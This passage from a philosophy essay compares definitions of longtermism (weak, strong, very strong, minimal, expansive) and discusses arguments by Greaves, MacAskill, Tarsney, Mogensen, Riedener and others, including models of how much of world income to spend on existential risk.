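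Thorstad's swamping claim resembles the size clause, but it requires only that the far-future benefit be larger, not much larger. Suppose the only options are a benefit of 11 units in the far future and a benefit of 10 in the near future. The far-future option is best, and its benefit swamps the other in Thorstad's sense. But both 2021 clauses fail, because the near-future option is within 10 per cent of the best and does nothing for the far future. The margin matters when someone tries to derive a duty from the claim about value.

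### From the best option to a duty

The 2021 form of deontic strong longtermism also has two parts. In the most important decision situations, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and one ought to choose an option whose far-future benefits are much larger than its near-future benefits. "Ought", like "best", is meant ex ante.

Greaves and MacAskill use the high stakes to argue from a claim about value to a claim about duty. In 2019 they argued that moral constraints and personal freedoms tend to give way when enough is at stake, so that one ought to do what is best. Their 2021 argument is more cautious, and *Summary*, Thornley's plain-language account of the paper, breaks its main premise into three conditions. If some actions have much better effects than all others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint,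 then we should perform one of them. The last condition partly answers the worry about mistreating people for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the French Revolution's long-term benefits, if it had any, would not justify the guillotine, because serious constraints are closer to absolute and because there is almost always a harmless way to achieve something similar.

Mogensen doubts that high stakes create duties so reliably. In T. M. Scanlon's thought experiment, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers are watching. If the viewers' enjoyment adds up, leaving him there is the better outcome when the audience is large enough, but on this view we still ought to help him.

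Mogensen considers another case more important. Hiroko can conceive a child now, who will be blind, or wait a year and conceive a different child, who will be sighted. If blindness lowers wellbeing, it would be better to wait. But the blind child would not otherwise exist, so it is at least plausible that Hiroko has no duty to wait. If she faced the same choice repeatedly, the total difference in value could grow without limit, and she would presumably still have no duty to wait. Most attempts to improve the far future also change who will live in it, so the axiological thesis could be true even if the deontic thesis is false.

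Mogensen was answering the 2019 argument, but Hiroko's case also seems to be a problem for the 2021 one. Waiting violates no constraint, and Mogensen lets us suppose that Hiroko loses nothing by waiting. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policies also change who will exist, and that governments clearly ought to act on climate change. This is a good reason to think that we have some duties to people whose existence depends on our choices, but a weaker reason to think that we must choose a near-best option, since a government can act on climate change without doing nearly the most good it could.

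### Very strong longtermism

MacAskill's 2019 post describes very strong longtermism in one line, as the view that long-run outcomes are "of overwhelming importance". The post later defines longtermism and strong longtermism more carefully, but not the very strong view, and his November 2021 note doesn't mention it. In the comments he wrote that certain further assumptions lead to "strong or very strong longtermism", without saying what would decide between them. The only other clue is a footnote about Beckstead. MacAskill thought that Beckstead's Main Thesis, about what matters most in expectation, resembled strong longtermism, while the title *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* suggested the very strong view. Since Beckstead wrote both, he may not have had two views in mind.

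"Overwhelming" could refer to a larger benefit ratio. In that case, the closest thing to a formal definition is "large-margin axiological strong longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill's name for a premise of the 2019 argument from high stakes. This premise holds that the best options for the very long-run future are enormously better overall than even the best options for the short run. They noted that it goes "importantly beyond" their ordinary thesis but did not say how large a margin counts as enormous.

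Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives on average. By their 2021 estimates, spending it on making artificial intelligence safer does as much good as saving 100 lives if the expected future population is very restricted, and a trillion lives on their main estimate. The AI spending therefore does between 4,000 and 40 trillion times as much good as the bednets. If very strong longtermism is a view about this ratio, anyone who accepts strong longtermism because of these numbers has also accepted the very strong view.

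"Overwhelming" might instead refer to scope, meaning the range of decisions the claim covers. Thorstad attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt the idea that even the choice of what to discuss at dinner should serve goals that stand in for far-future value. But scope is independent of ratio, since far-future effects could slightly outweigh near-future ones in every decision, or outweigh them a billionfold in only one. Greaves and Tarsney's term "expansive longtermism" better fits a claim of wide scope, and Beckstead's restriction to a global perspective suggests that he did not mean "overwhelming" in that sense.

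Some evidence also supports reading the word as a claim about duty. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, according to common sense, we should have significant concern for the long-term future, but not an "overwhelming" degree of it. On this reading, a very strong longtermist would let few personal projects or obligations compete with the far future. Beckstead, however, set aside the question of how much the present generation should sacrifice.

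The larger ratio is probably the best reading. MacAskill's three views go from particular concern, to the greatest concern, to overwhelming importance, which look like points on a single scale. Someone who just picks the best option would choose risk reduction over bednets whether the ratio were 50 or 50 million. The size of the ratio matters when something counts against the far future. A funder who gives benefits to the very poor a hundred times the usual weight would choose bednets if the ratio were 50, but not if it were 4,000. A funder who distrusts all estimates about the far future, and divides them by a million, would still choose risk reduction if the ratio were 40 trillion. A high ratio also strengthens the argument from high stakes, so a very strong view about value makes a stricter duty easier to defend, although Mogensen's objection would apply just as much.

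## Which definition is most defensible and most useful

Weak longtermism is easier to defend than strong longtermism, because anyone who thinks the long-term future is *the* key priority must also think it is *a* key priority. But the definition that is easiest to defend may not be the most useful. The claim that future people matter at all is even easier to defend, and hardly anyone needs a word for it. A name is useful when it picks out a claim that some people reject and that changes what people do when they accept it.

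### What critics of the strong view can accept

Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that we should care less about people in the far future than about our contemporaries. He thinks it is inauthentic to act for the sake of something whose value we don't appreciate. A Zen teacher who privately finds meditation tedious is inauthentic in this way. Life in a million years will probably be so unlike ours that we can't properly appreciate what will make it good. He also thinks that helping people in the far future adds much less meaning to our lives than helping people now. The United States might therefore be right to help Ukraine instead of spending the money on AI safety, even if AI safety would do more good in expectation.

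Riedener argues against the view that what we ought to do depends almost exclusively on very long-term effects. He calls this view "longtermism", but he adds that there is no consensus about what the word means and that his arguments may be compatible with the weak view, depending on what "a key priority" means. He also finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. He would probably object more to MacAskill's minimal definition of 2019, which said that future people matter just as much as present people. Dropping that clause made the weak view easier to defend.

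Some critics reject the weak view too. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, separates "moderate" from "radical" longtermism and objects to both because both depend on the utilitarian idea that the right response to value is to maximise it. This objection applies to one argument for the weak view rather than to the definition, which doesn't mention maximising. Someone could make the long-term future a key priority simply because they think it unjust to leave later generations a ruined planet.

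Some effective altruists have tried to define a more exact middle position, "regular" longtermism, which gives the near and far future roughly equal weight. It would still justify much more work on existential risk than the world does now. But "equal weight" could mean spending equally on each or valuing benefits to each equally. Suppose that, for the same money, project A scores 10 for the near future and 0 for the far future, project B scores 7 and 7, and project C scores 0 and 10. Dividing the money equally between A and C gets 5 and 5, but someone who gives the two scores equal weight should put everything into B. It is also hard to justify any particular split. If everyone counts equally and we choose by total benefit, the far future gets nearly all the weight. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason to choose a half.

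### Defending the weak claim and acting on the strong one

Critics also suspect longtermists of defending the weak claim in public while acting on the strong one. Democracy's *the long long long run*, another review of MacAskill's book, asks what we should make of a philosopher who "compromises the logic of an argument in order to make it palatable". Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains more mildly that the book is ambiguous about how seriously to take longtermism, and so about how much to spend on it.

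This charge has some merit, because the usual arguments for the weak view seem to support a stronger one. Riedener reconstructs the argument for the strong view from four premises. The first three are that the long-term future may concern about a septillion people (10²⁴), that they matter as much as we do, and that we can affect their lives. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them all means affecting a quadrillion people in expectation. The fourth premise is that if we can expect to help so many people, we simply ought to do it. Riedener notes that MacAskill's book leaves out this premise and therefore reaches a weaker conclusion. But someone who accepts the first three premises needs a reason not to accept the fourth.

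In its introduction to longtermism, 80,000 Hours offers respectable reasons for not letting the far future override everything else. It gives extra weight to the present generation because of moral uncertainty, and it points out that a longtermist can accept moral rules that forbid some actions whatever their consequences. But these reasons don't determine how large a share the far future should get, so they don't answer Plant's complaint.

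The usual reply to the charge is that the two claims now have separate names. MacAskill gave a version of this reply in a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. He preferred to promote the weak view, he wrote, because he was more confident of it and because it "gets almost all the value", since strong longtermism recommends the same actions most of the time at the current level of spending. This is a good answer to an accusation of deceit, since he stated both views openly and had already co-written a paper defending the strong one. But if the two views mostly recommend the same actions, a donor's choices don't reveal which one she holds. A foundation that spends everything on preventing pandemics might think that the far future outweighs all else, or only that governments neglect it badly. MacAskill added that he wanted to promote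 what "we fundamentally believe", or a weaker version that is "on track" towards it, which will not reassure a critic who sees the weak view as a first step towards the strong one.

Separate names also help only if people use them. In September 2020, more than a year after MacAskill's proposal, Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, explained longtermism on its podcast as the idea that what matters most about our actions is their very long-term effects (Koehler, Todd and colleagues 2020, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*). The organisation's introduction to longtermism now describes improving the prospects of future generations as "among the most morally important things we can do". A listener who remembered the podcast could reasonably think that 80,000 Hours had retreated to a weaker claim.

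### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney ask instead how much of life the strong thesis covers. They take as given the standard argument for it, which is that new technologies such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI might cause human extinction or something equally bad, and that society could do a lot to reduce these risks. On this argument, spending to reduce them does far more good than anything that mainly helps people in the next century, because nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future.

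Greaves and Tarsney argue that this establishes only minimal longtermism. Minimal longtermism is the claim that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. It could be true even if nothing else would improve the far future, if the far future had no bearing on most decisions, and if the case for more spending ended at less than 2 per cent of world GDP. According to expansive longtermism, there are many ways to greatly improve the far future, and far-future effects should decide nearly all choices by nearly everyone. On this view, that would probably remain true for decades even if more than 50 per cent of world GDP went to the far future. Someone can hold the expansive view on one of these matters and the minimal view on the others.

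The effects of most attempts to influence the far future become harder to predict the further ahead we look. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Faster economic growth is less promising than it seems, because if wellbeing and population eventually level off, growth only gets us to that level sooner. Settling space sooner might raise the level, since the number of galaxies within reach falls every year. Greaves and Tarsney consider this one of the two best candidates outside risk reduction, along with investing money for future philanthropists to spend. They are much less sure about improving moral values or political institutions, because people have competed to do this for thousands of years and nothing guarantees that an improvement will last. They also point out that risk reduction is a broad category, which can include better forecasting and better health systems in poor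 countries.

**Decisions.** A transport minister can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that directly reduces the risk of nuclear war, so the standard argument doesn't apply directly to their decisions. An expansive longtermist can reply that almost every choice slightly affects something that matters in the long run, such as economic growth or education. Greaves and Tarsney call this the "many levers" argument, and its force depends on the size of the stakes. Suppose that saving a dollar on breakfast eventually adds a millionth of a dollar to spending on existential risk. If that spending does 100 times as much good as spending on bednets, the effect is worth a hundredth of a cent given to bednets, which is less than the pleasure of a better breakfast. If it does a trillion times as much good, the effect is worth a million dollars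 given to bednets. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because estimates of the stakes vary so widely. Todd, despite his strong definition, said that most of what we do probably has no very long-term effects, or none that we know of.

**Resources.** To estimate how much the world should spend, Greaves and Tarsney assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending halves the value of the next dollar. They suppose that the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on existential risk. Let *r* be the number of times as much good the next dollar does there as it would do for someone living on $500 a year. Shared equally, 4 per cent of world GDP would give everyone $500. The best ratio of risk spending to consumption is then 0.001*r* to 4, so the best share of GDP to spend on existential risk is

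*r* / (*r* + 4,000)

If *r* is 10, this comes to 0.25 per cent. It rises to 2 per cent when *r* is about 80, 50 per cent when *r* is 4,000, and about 71 per cent when *r* is 10,000, which would leave each person about $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put *r* at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, so people who agree on the strong thesis can disagree about how to use most of the world's income.

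Spending a large share of resources on the long-term future need not make life bleak. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes, with just enough rice and beans to keep them going and little healthcare or art. They think this is less likely to be the best plan than one that reduces risk effectively through good government, education and prosperity, partly because people living so austerely would burn out or rebel. Under the second plan, much of the spending would also benefit people alive now.

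"Minimal" and "expansive" describe the scope of longtermism, while "strong" and "very strong" describe how much the far future counts where the thesis applies. Scope and strength can vary separately, but in practice they are sometimes linked. In the logarithmic model, for example, a higher ratio calls for more spending.

Minimal longtermism also differs from the weak view. Someone can accept weak longtermism and reject minimal longtermism if they think that the best way to help distant generations is to strengthen democracy and that the technological risks are exaggerated.

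### Would "existential risk" be a better name?

If reducing a few technological risks is the only workable way to improve the far future, Greaves and Tarsney think it would be "equally true and more informative" to name those risks instead of using the broad label "longtermist". That label might even do harm, because hopeless projects would share it with an extremely valuable one.

Several writers made a similar suggestion in 2022, mostly because they thought the philosophy was unnecessary. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what effective altruists wanted people to do: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He worked full-time on AI safety, but he gave less weight to distant people than to present ones and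 did not really consider himself a longtermist.

In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias imagined researchers studying bednets who discover a malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. He argued that they would need to persuade people that the parasite existed, but wouldn't need to persuade them of the moral outlook that had led the researchers to study bednets.

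Alexander tried to work out when the two outlooks would recommend different actions. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation, and he estimated that saving 7,000 lives through the best charities would cost $30 million. Someone who counts only present people should therefore be willing to pay up to $30 million for the reduction. He doubted that longtermists were asking for anything so expensive, and thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction.

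This shows at most that the two outlooks agreed about the projects available in 2022. If people fund all the cheap projects, and the next one costs $300 million for the same reduction, someone who counts only present people should prefer bednets, while a longtermist may well still prefer the project. MacAskill called the agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" for this reason. The two outlooks also differ in a way that doesn't depend on price. Nanda acknowledged that longtermists care a lot about whether a catastrophe kills 99 per cent of people or everyone, and that he cares less. A shelter that would let a few thousand people survive and rebuild is therefore much more valuable to a longtermist than to Nanda.

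MacAskill's main reply was that a movement should promote its goals rather than its current means. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who cares about animals. Someone who works on AI only because it might kill them could decide that the personal benefits outweigh the risk, and start trying to speed AI up. MacAskill was also unconvinced that "existential risk" was the more attractive phrase. In message tests by Rethink Priorities, "long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk" both did better than "existential risk".

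The case for the broader word is stronger if people can do something for the far future besides preventing catastrophes. *Better Futures*, a series of essays (MacAskill, 2025), argues that they can. It uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but would then achieve on average only 10 per cent of the value it could. The expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent would bring it to 9 per cent, while raising the quality of the future from 10 to 20 per cent would bring it to 16 per cent. This example doesn't show which improvement is easier to make, but the series concludes that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority. It argues that only a narrow range of futures would be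 mostly great, that society is unlikely to reach one by default, and that some near-term events will have lasting and predictable effects on how good the future is.

If this is right, naming the movement after extinction risk would leave out a large part of its subject. "Existential risk" in Bostrom's sense might cover more of it, because a permanently mediocre future could count as a drastic loss of potential. But Alexander preferred the phrase because it made clear to listeners that they and everyone they know might die, and that meaning is lost if the phrase also covers a safe, comfortable but mediocre future.

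Others doubt that anyone can reliably make a surviving civilisation better. In her review of MacAskill's book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, Piper calls his views eccentric even within his own movement. 80,000 Hours reports that she asks how many past attempts to shape the long-term future succeeded, and observes that institutions often outlive their founders but come to hold quite different values. She still supports work to prevent extinction. If she is right, "existential risk" is a more informative name than "longtermism", but the reverse is true if MacAskill is right. The weak definition has the advantage that both can use it without first settling this disagreement.

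### Longtermism as an idea and as a movement

Yglesias distinguishes longtermism as an idea from longtermism as a movement, and points out that movements consist of people and institutions, which can change their aims while keeping their names. "Longtermist" therefore has two meanings. It can refer to someone who believes the thesis, such as a philosopher who accepts strong longtermism but spends her career on medieval logic, or to someone who works on the problems that believers usually favour, such as AI risk. Nanda was a longtermist only in the second sense. People who say in a survey that they are longtermists could belong to either group or both.

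In Hear This Idea's *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*, Todd describes longtermism as an intellectual movement, mainly a set of ideas, whereas effective altruism is also a community of people trying to do something together. He adds that longtermism concerns when the benefits arrive, not how long the work takes. Persuading two governments this week not to start a nuclear war would be a longtermist project, while a fifty-year plan to restore a cathedral probably would not.

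The weak definition has become common in academic writing but has not displaced the strong one, and both appear in the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The publisher's description of the book uses the weak wording, but the editors' outline uses "axiological longtermism" for the strong view that an action's value depends primarily on its long-term effects. The chapters by Riedener and by Greaves and Tarsney use "longtermism" alone for a strong view.

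Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses MacAskill's weak wording almost exactly. Thorstad co-edited the Oxford volume, so this is not independent evidence of how philosophers use the word. Thorstad argues that leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. This may weaken the case for longtermism, Thorstad suggests, because many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. How much weaker the case would become depends on the definition. A weak longtermist who stopped worrying about AI could still make the long-term future a key priority by working on pandemics or political institutions, whereas minimal longtermists would lose one of the main risks they think people should address.
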